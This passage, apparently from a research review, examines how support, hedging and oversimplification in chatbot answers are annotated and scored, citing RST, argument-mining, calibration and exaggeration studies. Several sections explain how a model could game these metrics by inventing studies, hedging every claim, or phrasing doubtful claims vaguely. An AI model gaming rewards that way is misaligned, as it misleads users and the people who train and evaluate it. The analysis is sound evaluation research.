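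The usual way to compare two trees is to count matching joins. Each tree here has two joins, and only the one that covers the whole answer has the same span in both, so the trees match on half of their spans. But that join is labeled Evidence in one tree and Concession in the other, so if labels must match too, two careful readers of a 23-word answer could get an agreement score of zero.

### How well people and parsers agree on trees

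With enough training, annotators can do much better than that. In January 2001, three of Carlson and colleagues' annotators, all professional language analysts, independently analyzed five new documents. Their kappa was 0.97 for units, 0.90 for spans, 0.86 for nucleus and satellite, and 0.76 for relations, up from 0.60 nine months earlier.

More recently, Hewett and Stede (2025), in *Disagreements in analyses of rhetorical text structure*, compared pairs of trees that trained annotators had built from identical units for 156 English and German texts. The two annotators made exactly the same decision 49% of the time for texts from the Treebank, 29% for speeches at the UN Security Council, and 26% for German newspaper texts. These percentages measure something different from the older kappas, so they don't show that annotators got worse.

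Hewett and Stede also had a third annotator review 135 cases in the German texts where the first two had joined the same units but chosen different relations. One of the choices looked wrong in only 25 cases. In 72, both readings were reasonable, and many of these disagreements were about whether to infer a causal link when the writer hadn't used a word like "because". Chatbot answers often put two facts side by side without such a word. For example, "Coffee drinkers die less often. They also exercise more" could be a list of facts or an explanation.

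Parsers are programs that build the trees. Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, tested several kinds on the Treebank using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the parser's joins that are correct with the share of the human joins it found. Starting from raw text, their best parser scored 98.2 for finding units but 55.1 for fully labeled joins, both records. When a parser is given the human-marked units, the best published score they cite is 58.1.

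Morey, Muller and Asher (2017), in *How much progress have we made on RST discourse parsing?*, calculated that two human annotators score only 55.0 against each other on the same measure. The human figure comes from 53 articles, only five of them in the set used to test parsers, so the comparison is approximate. Still, a score of 55 suggests that current parsers match a human tree about as well as a second human would, at least for English newspaper articles. On German newspaper commentaries, Gessler and Zeldes's best result from raw text was 18.2.

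Accuracy is also much lower on long spans than on short ones, which the average doesn't show. Gessler and Zeldes's parsers correctly identified 91% to 94% of spans made of two units, but the best parser found only 59% of spans with nine to sixteen units. Parsers therefore usually group two neighboring clauses correctly, but they are much less reliable at identifying whether a whole paragraph supports the answer's main point, which is what someone scoring a long answer would most want to know.

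A developer also can't rely on just asking a large language model for the tree. DeepSeek V4 Pro, given worked examples but no training for the task, scored 28.2, partly because 9 of its 38 outputs weren't well-formed trees. Gessler and Zeldes left out the strongest closed models so that others could reproduce their results, and those models might do better.

*RAG-RST* (Sediqin and Argamon, 2026) reports a much higher score of 67.4 for a parser that looks up fifty similar labeled examples before choosing each relation. But it describes its measure as "the original RST-Parseval variant", and Morey and colleagues found that RST-Parseval gives higher scores than the stricter measure, with 64.7 instead of 55.0 for the same pairs of human trees. The 67.4 is therefore a nine-point lead over 58.1 only if both parsers were tested the same way.

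Imperfect trees can still be useful. *Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had a language model draw RST trees for the passages it retrieved, link the passages to each other, and use both to plan its answer. In the paper's example, vitamin D lowered flu incidence by 12% in one passage but had no significant overall effect in another. The model can reconcile the two by limiting the first result to deficient adults in winter. Leaving out the trees reduced the system's score on a test of long documents from 62.1 to 56.2. Other researchers have used discourse trees as a training reward.

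### Claims, premises and kinds of evidence

An RST tree has to include every unit of a text, but argument mining picks out only the argument and can link statements that are far apart. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) divides argument mining into four steps: cut the text into segments, label each segment (for example, as a claim or premise), decide which segments are linked, and label each link as support or attack.

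In answer B, "Probably a little" is the claim, and the cohort finding is a premise that supports it. The remark about healthier people attacks the step from the finding to the claim. This target is less clear because the remark doesn't contradict the finding or imply that coffee is useless. Some annotation schemes have a separate label, "undercut", for this kind of attack. With only "support" and "attack" available, an annotator would have to link the remark to the claim, which loses the distinction between attacking a claim and attacking the step that leads to it.

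Finding the right stretch of text is harder for programs than labeling it. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) uses two standard collections, one of student essays and one of abstracts from clinical trials, and counts a claim or premise as found only if its boundaries exactly match those marked by humans. The system did substantially better when given those boundaries. *ArgBench* (2026), a set of argumentation tests for language models, avoids the problem by treating every sentence as one segment. That makes scoring easier, but B's evidence and reason for doubt share a sentence, so they would get a single label.

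Attack links are another weak point because they are rare in the training data. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) had language models debate whether and how two statements were linked, with one model arguing for a label, one arguing against it, and a third deciding. This method and the other generative methods in the paper, none of them trained for the task, beat an older type of model that was. They scored higher on macro F1, which counts rare labels as heavily as common ones, probably because the trained model had seen too few attacks. Labeling attacks correctly matters for chatbot answers, since B is more careful than A largely because it includes an attack on its own claim. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2, still calls it an open question how closely language models can reproduce human labels for these links.

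Annotators can also label the kind of evidence a premise offers, commonly as a study, expert testimony or an anecdote. "Large cohort studies find that coffee drinkers die less often" reports a study, "My cardiologist says coffee is fine" is expert testimony, and "My grandmother drank four cups a day and lived to 97" is an anecdote. These labels are useful for checking whether a medical answer relies on anecdotes, but they are only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. A survey of thirty students and a trial with thirty thousand patients both count as studies, and B gets the study label without naming any study.

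### Sentence roles in long answers

Trees and argument links were designed mainly for news, essays and debates. Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, instead started from answers to questions and defined six roles for a sentence:

- **Summary:** gives the main content of the answer and could often stand alone.
- **Answer:** explains or elaborates on the summary.
- **Example:** illustrates a point with a particular thing or situation.
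- **Auxiliary information:** adds related facts or background that nobody asked for.
- **Organizational:** tells readers how the answer will proceed ("There are a few reasons").
- **Miscellaneous:** anything else, including where the answer came from and what it leaves out.

In B, "Probably a little" is a summary and the long second sentence is an answer. The answer role is easy to assign, but it doesn't capture the shift in the middle of the sentence, where the writer starts to question their own evidence.

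The researchers applied the roles to 3,916 sentences from 640 answers. The answers came from Reddit users explaining things in simple terms, paid writers using a search engine, and existing Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Source | Summary | Answer | Example | Auxiliary | Organizational | Misc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 28% | 30% | 13% | 18% | 1% | 10% |
| Paid writers | 35% | 28% | 8% | 26% | 3% | 0% |
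| Wikipedia | 35% | 21% | 5% | 39% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Crowd workers found the roles too difficult in a pilot, so three linguistics students labeled each answer instead. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.44. They most often confused the answer role with the summary and auxiliary information roles, which means they disagreed about how much of a text a reader needs. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reward supporting detail and penalize padding, because the students agreed least about the boundary between the two.

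The students also labeled 115 answers from a 2021 question-answering system. There were originally 193, but crowd workers had judged 78 invalid, mostly because they didn't answer the question. The remaining answers had more auxiliary sentences and fewer summaries and examples than Reddit users' answers, and kappa fell to 0.31. Today's chatbots are far better at staying on the question, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. The low kappa still suggests that guidelines developed on human answers may work less well on a model's.

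A program trained on the Reddit answers gave 54% of sentences the same role as the majority of students did, about as often as one student agreed with another (55%). On the 2021 system's answers, the program was 46% accurate, compared with 57% for the students.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Structure Measuring*, turned the roles into a score for coherence. They divide a new answer and a reference answer into N parts, work out the share of each role in every part, and average the differences:

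D = (1/N) × Σ KL(p_n ‖ q_n)

Here p_n and q_n are the shares of the roles in part n of the reference and of the new answer. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they become more different. If the first third of the reference is all summary and the first third of the new answer is half summary and half example, KL for that third is log 2, or 0.69. If the other two thirds match, D is 0.23. To test the score, Liu and colleagues shuffled the sentences of an answer in two ways and asked people which version was more coherent. The score agreed with people's choices at a kappa of 0.49. An answer whose facts are all wrong could still get a perfect score, because the score measures whether the parts come in a familiar order.

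### Specificity and sufficiency

Annotators can mark how specific the support is as well as where it is, since its location alone doesn't show how good it is. A sentence is more specific the more narrowly it picks out a thing, event or amount. On the RST site, specificity is part of the definition of Elaboration, a relation in which the satellite adds detail by going from a set to a member, a whole to a part, a process to a step, or a general statement to a specific one. Xu and colleagues found that example sentences tend to be more specific than other answer sentences. They also cite Annie Louis and Ani Nenkova, who used existing discourse annotations to train a program to tell general sentences from specific ones.

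Numbers and names are signs that a claim is specific, but a specific claim can still lack support. A's "three cups a day" is more specific than B's "a little", yet nothing supports it. Xu and colleagues noticed that people often use hypothetical examples, which can make a claim easier to understand without giving a reason to believe it. In the Reddit answers, example sentences also shared fewer words with the relevant source documents than summary and answer sentences did, so they may be harder to check.

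Local sufficiency, or whether the premises are enough for the conclusion, is closer to what readers want from support. It is also harder to judge, and even the Dagstuhl experts agreed only moderately about it. Writing out Toulmin's warrant, the rule that links a reason to a claim, can make the judgment more concrete. In *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024) had language models do this. They point out that if the warrant is false, the claim doesn't follow from the reason.

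In one of the test arguments, the writer says that some criminals enjoy prison and that the state therefore needs the death penalty as a deterrent. GPT-4 supplied the warrant that the death penalty will deter people from horrific crimes. Writing out the warrant makes it clear that this is the point in dispute and that nothing in the argument supports it. GPT-4 named a claim, a reason and a warrant for at least 99% of the test arguments, so it can follow the format, but deciding whether a warrant is true still takes knowledge of the subject.

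### Adding a false detail to answer A

None of these schemes requires the support to be true. Suppose answer A continued with an invented trial: "In a ten-year trial, 20,000 adults drank either three cups a day or none, and the coffee drinkers had 30% fewer deaths." An annotator who followed the guidelines would mark the new sentence as follows.

| Scheme | Mark | What the mark requires |
|---|---|---|
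| RST | Evidence | readers find it credible and believe the claim more |
| RST, another reading | Elaboration | it adds detail about the claim |
| Argument mining | premise, support link, "study" | the writer offers research as a reason |
| Sentence roles | answer | it explains or elaborates on the summary |
| Specificity | high | it describes a particular case, with figures |
| Local sufficiency | higher than before | if true, it would help to justify the conclusion |

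The invented trial improves A on every measure of support in the table. A now scores much higher than B on specificity. Its sufficiency score might rise from 1 to 2 out of 3, because a trial that assigned people to drink coffee would address the worry about healthier people, although it still wouldn't show that three cups are better than one. The definition of Evidence favors a good fabrication because it depends on what readers find credible. A model could learn to raise these scores by making up studies, and crowd preference ratings might not penalize this either, because users tend to like answers with citations.

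Local acceptability is the only quality in the Dagstuhl taxonomy that could be used to detect an invented trial. But an invented trial with a plausible size and result looks believable to anyone who doesn't search for it. Xu and colleagues' students weren't supposed to search, because their task was to label each sentence's purpose without judging whether the sentence was correct.

Checking facts wouldn't be enough either. If the trial were replaced with "Finns drink more coffee than almost anyone, and on average they live past 80", both halves of the sentence would be true, and it would again get a support link. Its warrant would be something like "if people in a country drink a lot of coffee and live long, the coffee is protecting them", which ignores Finland's wealth and health care. An annotator who looked up the facts would reject the trial but accept the sentence about Finns, unless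 the guidelines also required writing out the warrant and judging it.

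## How hedging is detected and matched to real uncertainty

The invented trial made answer A look better supported without making it any truer. Hedging can mislead in the same way, because a writer can put "probably" in front of any claim. But hedges are easier to find than support is, and researchers have ways to check whether a particular "probably" is justified.

### What hedges and boosters do

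In *Hedges* (1973), the linguist George Lakoff used "hedge" for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was interested in how such words affect statements about categories. "A robin is sort of a bird" sounds false, because a robin is a bird, but "a penguin is sort of a bird" sounds true or nearly true. His list includes "strictly speaking" and "very", which few researchers would now call hedges. It also includes "somewhat", so answer B's "a little" would probably have qualified.

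Later definitions are mostly about commitment. The applied linguist Ken Hyland, in *Disciplines and Discourses*, describes hedges as devices that "withhold complete commitment to a proposition", so that a claim comes across as an opinion rather than a fact. Boosters, such as "definitely", express certainty. In 240 research articles from eight disciplines, he found 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words.

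Writers hedge for reasons besides uncertainty. Hyland argues that a hedge also leaves readers room to disagree. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan et al., 2012) gives the example of James Watson and Francis Crick, who announced their model of DNA with the words "We wish to suggest a structure". Scholars still argue about whether they meant to be modest. RMIT's *Writing with authority*, a guide for student researchers, recommends hedges as a guard against criticism. If a chatbot writes "this may not apply to everyone", the sentence could express real doubt, soften the answer out of politeness or guard against blame, and an annotator would mark the same hedge in each case.

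### Marking the cue and its scope

The best-known guidelines for marking hedges come from biomedicine. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, had two linguists independently annotate more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. A third linguist settled their disagreements. For every hedge, the annotators marked a cue, which is the shortest expression that conveys the uncertainty, and a scope, which is the longest stretch of text that the uncertainty could cover. Here is one of their sentences, with the cue in bold and the scope in parentheses:

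Mild bladder wall thickening (**raises the question of** cystitis).

Neither "raises" nor "question" expresses doubt by itself, so the whole phrase is the cue. The scope starts at the cue and leaves out the thickening, because the radiologist is sure about the thickening and unsure only about the cystitis. A single label for the whole sentence would lose this distinction, and so would a summary that dropped the qualifier.

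The two linguists agreed fairly well. With one linguist's marks as the reference for the other's, F1 for hedge cues was 84 in radiology reports, 79 in abstracts and 78 in full papers. F1 for the exact scope was 82 in radiology reports but only 63 in full papers, where sentences are longer. F1 isn't corrected for chance, but two people rarely mark the same few words by accident.

A list of cue words can't replace annotators, because many words are hedges only some of the time. In radiology reports, "or" was a hedge in 98% of its uses, typically because the radiologist was choosing between two diagnoses. In abstracts, it was a hedge in only 9%. "Appear" is a hedge in "the treatment appears to work" but not in a sentence about when fly larvae appear. "Cannot be completely excluded" means that something is possible, even though it looks like a negation.

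### Why weasel words are harder to detect

In 2010, 23 teams competed to build hedge detectors for the CoNLL shared task, an annual contest in language processing. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the contest's two collections of text. One contained biology texts annotated by BioScope's rules. The other contained Wikipedia paragraphs in which annotators marked "weasel words", phrases that make a statement sound important though it is vague or evasive. An example is "Some people claim that this results in a better taste", which doesn't identify the people.

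The best program scored an F1 of 86.4 at finding uncertain sentences in the biology papers. The best score on Wikipedia was 60.2, from a program that missed almost half of the uncertain sentences. Finding the exact cue and scope in biology papers was about as hard as finding uncertain sentences on Wikipedia, with a best score of 57.3. *You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) lists later records of 86.22 for biology and 67.52 for Wikipedia, and reports a new score of 70.24 on Wikipedia. The gap narrowed because scores rose on Wikipedia but not on biology papers.

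Farkas and colleagues suggest that biologists hedge in relatively simple patterns, while weasel words are more diverse. "Many", "widely", "most prominent" and "it is known" can be weasels or can be justified, depending on context. "Many beetles live in forests" is harmless, while "many experts disagree" needs a source. A program therefore has to judge whether the writer supports the statement, which is a different task from spotting a hedge. The guidelines also list "clearly" and "obviously", which Hyland defines as boosters. Because "uncertain" in the Wikipedia data often means "unsupported", a developer who trained a hedge detector on these data would be mixing hedging with lack of support.

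Detectors also transfer poorly to new kinds of text. Choi and colleagues trained one on the CoNLL data to study articles about genetically modified food, but it wasn't accurate enough to use. Even two human annotators labeling the same 200 sentences reached a kappa of only 0.67. One annotator thought "more than threefold" made a sentence uncertain.

Scientists can express uncertainty without a cue word, for example by describing a study's limitations or saying that its results may not generalize (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025, *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*). Ningrum and colleagues' program matches patterns longer than a cue word and checks whether a writer is reporting their own doubts or somebody else's. It labeled sentences from scholarly articles with 81% accuracy, better than the large language models they compared it with.

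### The hedges in the coffee answers

Answer A ("Yes. Coffee lowers your risk, so drink three cups a day") has no hedges and no obvious boosters such as "clearly". Its certainty comes from the bare "yes" and the plain present tense, so counting boosters would not reveal that it overclaims.

B is "Probably a little. Large cohort studies find that coffee drinkers die less often during follow-up, but healthier people may simply drink more coffee." A simple word list would handle it as follows.

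| Words in B | Word list | Function in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | hedge | weakens the main claim |
| "a little" | depends on the list | gives the size of the effect, or weakens the claim |
| "studies find" | no hedge | reports a result without saying that coffee caused it |
| "may" | hedge | weakens the objection to the main claim |

The list correctly classifies "may" as a hedge, but a hedge count would misrepresent its effect. Without "may", the objection would be "healthier people simply drink more coffee". B would then have one fewer hedge but give readers more reason to doubt that coffee helps. Much of B's caution comes from the objection itself, so a search for cue words would miss it.

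### Faithful and calibrated hedges

After finding a hedge and its scope, researchers use two standards to judge whether the hedge is appropriate. A hedge is faithful if it expresses as much confidence as the speaker has, and calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches the chance that the claim is correct.

Suppose a model answers the same question twenty times and names the same person in thirteen of them. If 65% is a fair measure of its confidence, "likely" is a faithful hedge. The model's use of "likely" is calibrated if, across many claims, about 65% of those it calls likely are true. A model that learned a common myth during training might repeat it in every sample, and stating the myth without a hedge would then be faithful but badly calibrated.

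The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort claims into groups by how confident they sound, then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of claims in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Both standards require a number for each hedge. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a scale informed by a 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret such words:

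| Confidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| 0–0.10 | impossible |
| 0.10–0.20 | almost impossible |
| 0.20–0.30 | unlikely |
| 0.30–0.40 | somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40–0.55 | possible |
| 0.55–0.70 | likely |
| 0.70–0.80 | quite likely |
| 0.80–0.90 | very likely |
| 0.90–1.00 | certain |

Readers often disagree about how much confidence a hedged sentence expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had language models write 10,000 hedged sentences and asked crowd workers to score the confidence of each from 0 to 100, with five workers per sentence. They then identified the workers who had followed the instructions reliably, and kept only scores within one standard deviation of those workers' average for each level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, or about a quarter. About two thirds would have remained if everyone had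 scored like the reliable workers and the scores had followed a bell curve.

Some of the discarded scores were plainly mistakes, such as 100 for a sentence that declined to answer the question. But the filter also discards the score of a careful reader who takes "probably" to mean 90% when most people take it to mean 70%. This makes the dataset good for estimating a typical reading but poor for studying how much readers differ.

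Tao and colleagues used the cleaned scores to test a small model that estimates how confident a sentence sounds. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. They then used it to check chatbots' hedges on short factual questions. On one set, GPT-5 mini's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.48 with an ordinary prompt to 0.34 when it was told to hedge if uncertain, but the confidence its wording conveyed was still far from its accuracy.

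### Why counting hedges makes a bad reward

Suppose a model makes 100 claims. Its confidence is 1 for 50 of them, all of which are true, and 0.5 for the other 50, half of which are true. It could state every claim without hedging (expressing a confidence of 1), call every claim "quite likely" (0.75), or add "possibly" (0.5) to only the 50 uncertain claims.

| Wording | Hedges per claim | ECE | Average gap from the model's confidence | Chance that a right claim sounds surer than a wrong one |
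|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| "Quite likely" on everything | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| "Possibly" on the uncertain half | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 83% |

The last column compares a randomly chosen right claim with a randomly chosen wrong one and counts ties as half. A reward for hedge frequency is highest when a model calls every claim "quite likely", which doesn't help readers tell which claims to trust. A policy that started with well-placed hedges would earn more reward by also hedging the 50 claims it always gets right.

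Expected calibration error (ECE) can't show by itself whether hedges match the uncertainty of individual claims. If "quite likely" is read as 75% and 75% of a model's claims are true, the model gets a perfect score by calling every claim "quite likely". A useful reward has to compare each claim's wording with the confidence in that claim, or check whether the wording separates right claims from wrong ones. Training on crowd preferences may push the policy to stop hedging altogether, since raters and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower.

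### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues developed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which matches the hedging in each claim to the model's confidence in it. The method uses the model's own answers as training data and doesn't require checking which are correct.

1. **Sample answers.** The model answers each question several times, with some randomness. Suppose that, when asked who directed a film, it names Woody Allen in seven of ten answers and a different person in each of the other three.
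2. **Split each answer into assertions.** "Woody Allen directed it" is a single assertion, but a longer answer could contain several.
3. **Estimate the confidence in each assertion.** This is the share of the other samples that don't contradict it. For a Woody Allen answer, three of the other nine samples disagree, so confidence is 6/9, or 0.67. For each of the other three names, all nine disagree, and confidence is 0.
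4. **Insert the matching hedge.** At 0.67, the scale gives "likely", so the answer becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed it". Another language model can work the hedge into the sentence, or a template can add "It is likely" at the end.
5. **Fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.** The training data include the rare answers as well as the common one, so the model should keep giving each as often as before but with a suitable hedge.

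In their experiments, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They skipped step 2 because at least 98% of the answers contained just one assertion.

They scored faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between how confident an answer sounds and how confident the model is. They averaged within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands, to keep common confidence levels from dominating the score. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to confidence. The table shows faithfulness for OLMo2 13B, a fairly small open model, with accuracy in parentheses.

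| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 (23.6%) | 0.53 (44.7%) | 0.53 (66.1%) |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.58 (24.9%) | 0.60 (48.0%) | 0.59 (69.2%) |
| After FUT, with hedges worked into the sentence | 0.78 (21.9%) | 0.76 (41.4%) | 0.77 (65.7%) |

Training on PopQA improved hedging almost as much on the other two question sets, so the model didn't just memorize which PopQA questions were hard. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points compared with the ordinary prompt, and by more compared with the prompt asking for hedges. Hedges added at the end of the answer did slightly worse than hedges worked into it, scoring 0.73 on PopQA. On that set, 94 of 932 answers became less faithful after training with worked-in hedges. Faithfulness dropped most on questions where the model was confident but its new wording was too tentative.

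A faithful answer can still be strange. For example, when asked about a film's director, the tuned model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." On PopQA, it described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". The model was usually wrong on these questions, so low confidence was appropriate, but "I don't know" would have been more helpful. Contradictory samples show that the model has no settled answer, but readers will take "impossible" to mean that this particular answer is false. A different set of hedges, with "highly improbable" for the lowest confidence, scored 0.80, so developers can change the wording without losing faithfulness.

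If a model answered the coffee question with A's "yes" in all ten samples, FUT would teach it to write "It is certain that coffee lowers your risk", even if the evidence was weak. The samples would agree because the model had learned the claim thoroughly. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop a model from being confidently wrong, and they didn't test it on answers that weigh evidence over several sentences.

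### Allowing for readers who disagree

FUT gives each hedge a fixed range of confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead represents a sentence's confidence as a Beta distribution, which shows how readers' interpretations are spread between 0 and 1. Its parameters, α and β, determine the average interpretation, α / (α + β), and the concentration, α + β, which is higher when readers agree more. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(0.8, 0.2) both have an average of 0.8, but interpretations would mostly cluster around 0.8 in the first and vary widely in the second.

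Their method, RALC, rewrites an answer after the model has produced it:

1. Estimate a Beta distribution for the answer, either from its wording or from the model's behavior, such as how often repeated samples agree.
2. Correct the average with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known: new average = sigmoid(w × log(average / (1 − average)) + b). If the model tends to be overconfident and the fitted values are w = 0.5 and b = −0.3, an average of 0.8 becomes about 0.6. The concentration stays the same, so Beta(8, 2) becomes roughly Beta(6, 4).
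3. Look up hedges with a similar distribution in a prepared list.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those hedges.

The researchers tested RALC with five models on three sets of questions. It worked best when confidence was measured by agreement among twenty samples. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, this reduced calibration error by 59% and a measure called Faithfulness Divergence by 66%, averaged over the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the reductions were 50% and 22%. Measuring confidence by the answer's wording was less reliable, reducing Faithfulness Divergence on MMLU by only 11% on average. The standard deviation across models was 19 points, so some models probably gained nothing.

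These figures don't show whether RALC is better than FUT, because "faithfulness" means different things in the two papers. Yeh and colleagues compare an answer's wording with whether it is correct, not with the model's own confidence. Faithfulness Divergence multiplies the concentration by how much readers would have to change their beliefs on learning the truth. By the definitions above, it is closer to a measure of calibration for single answers. The "readers" were three small language models, which each scored every answer three times. The researchers checked these models against Tao and colleagues' human scores, but that dataset preserves little of the disagreement among people.

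Faithfulness Divergence would be risky as a training reward because it penalizes wrong answers less when readers disagree about how confident the answers sound. In one test, wrong answers that sounded confident to all readers had an average score of 2.93, while those with scattered readings averaged 0.49, though the latter also sounded somewhat less confident overall. A policy trained to lower the score could learn to phrase doubtful claims so vaguely that readers can't agree on what they mean. RALC doesn't exploit this, because it leaves the concentration of readings unchanged when it corrects an answer's confidence.

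## How oversimplification is measured

An answer can be simplistic in several ways, and no annotation scheme covers them all. Adding "probably" to answer A ("Yes. Coffee lowers your risk, so drink three cups a day") would make it less certain, but readers still wouldn't learn that the evidence comes from people who chose to drink coffee, or that those people may have been healthier to begin with. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines overclaiming as overstating a claim's scope, exclusivity or certainty, but measures only certainty and notes that overclaiming has no dedicated metric. Other researchers have measured how strong a causal claim is, how widely it applies, what the writer left out, and whether the writer connected competing views.

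### The strength of a causal claim

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) coded 462 press releases that leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. Its scale of causal claims has several steps between "unrelated" and "causes". *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) uses a four-point version.

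| Level | Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no relationship | "Coffee is unrelated to early death" |
| 1 | correlation | "Coffee drinkers die less often", "Coffee is linked to longer life" |
| 2 | conditional cause | "Coffee might lower the risk", "Coffee can lower the risk" |
| 3 | unconditional cause | "Coffee lowers the risk" |

Answer A makes a level 3 claim. If the cohort studies reported only an association (level 1), A is two levels too strong. Answer B ("Probably a little...") makes a level 2 claim, because it answers the question of whether coffee lowers the risk. On this scale B is also too strong, though most readers would call it careful.

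The bottom of the scale is odd because "Coffee has no effect on how long people live" gets a 0, even though it is as bold as A's claim. A writer who based the claim on a small study that found no significant difference would be overclaiming but would still get a 0.

Among press releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the research article did. When the release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The odds of exaggeration were about 4.3 (81/19) in the first case and 0.22 (18/82) in the second, an odds ratio of about 20. This doesn't prove that press releases mislead journalists, since some research articles may be easier to exaggerate. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with inflated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases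 following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that such claims later became less common.

When two of Sumner and colleagues' coders coded the same text, their kappa averaged 0.88, far above the agreement experts reached on argument quality. The coders could look for particular verbs instead of reporting an impression.

Wright and Augenstein turned the scale into a detection task by comparing the main claim of a press release with that of the article's abstract. The release made the stronger claim in 144 of the 663 pairs and the weaker one in 113, and the two claims matched in strength in 406. With a few hundred labeled sentences for training, a program that compared the two sentences directly reached an F1 of 47, averaged over the three outcomes. One that scored each sentence separately and then compared the scores reached 57, and 61 with more training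 data. Always guessing "same" would get about 25. The programs did worst when one text used "causes" and the other "may cause", which is the difference between A and a hedged version of it.

### How widely a claim applies

A claim can also be too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three kinds of statement that extend a finding beyond the people studied:

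- **Generics** describe a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". "Coffee drinkers live longer" could mean some, most or all of them.
- **Present-tense claims** turn what happened in a sample ("died less often") into something that holds now ("die less often").
- **Action-guiding claims** turn a finding into a recommendation.

They call a text's conclusions "generalized" if they include any of the three, and "restricted" otherwise. A is generalized because it includes all three. B is also generalized, because "coffee drinkers die less often" is a generic in the present tense, and hedges don't change the label. To count as restricted, B would need wording such as "in these studies, the coffee drinkers died less often". A yes-or-no label is therefore too coarse to distinguish the two answers.

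The researchers collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts were generalized, for the six newest models. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves were generalized.

| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
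| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models given this prompt, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made models more likely to produce them, but they didn't test this. They also report that Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, which is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its summaries were generalized twice as often as the abstracts.

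One study compared summaries of 100 full medical articles by several GPT models and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, but the difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 40% of the experts' summaries were generalized, for example, 76% of the models' summaries would be, which is less than twice as many. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles, so condensing an article doesn't require broadening its claims. However, these experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more.

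Two coders labeled the texts, and their agreement with a third person who checked 100 of them was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). This is probably more because tense and quantifiers are easy to recognize than because the three shared a view of what is too broad.

Readers respond to these details of grammar. In Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues' *Generics in science communication* (2026), 432 people rated findings worded in different ways. They thought past-tense versions applied to fewer people than generics did, but found the past-tense versions slightly more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did. When asked how to report a finding, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose a plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic 52% of the time. An LLM judge that also favors generics might not penalize one that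 a scientist would object to.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all ten models in the 2025 study, but newer models still change the strength of claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news, then had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain than the original. In the news rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings and GPT-5.4 changed 46%. Journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty 24% of the time, although the journalists weren't following the same instructions.

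Most of the models tested strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but GPT-5.4 strengthened 15% of the findings it rewrote as news and weakened about 31%. A measure that counts only exaggeration would miss most of GPT-5.4's errors.

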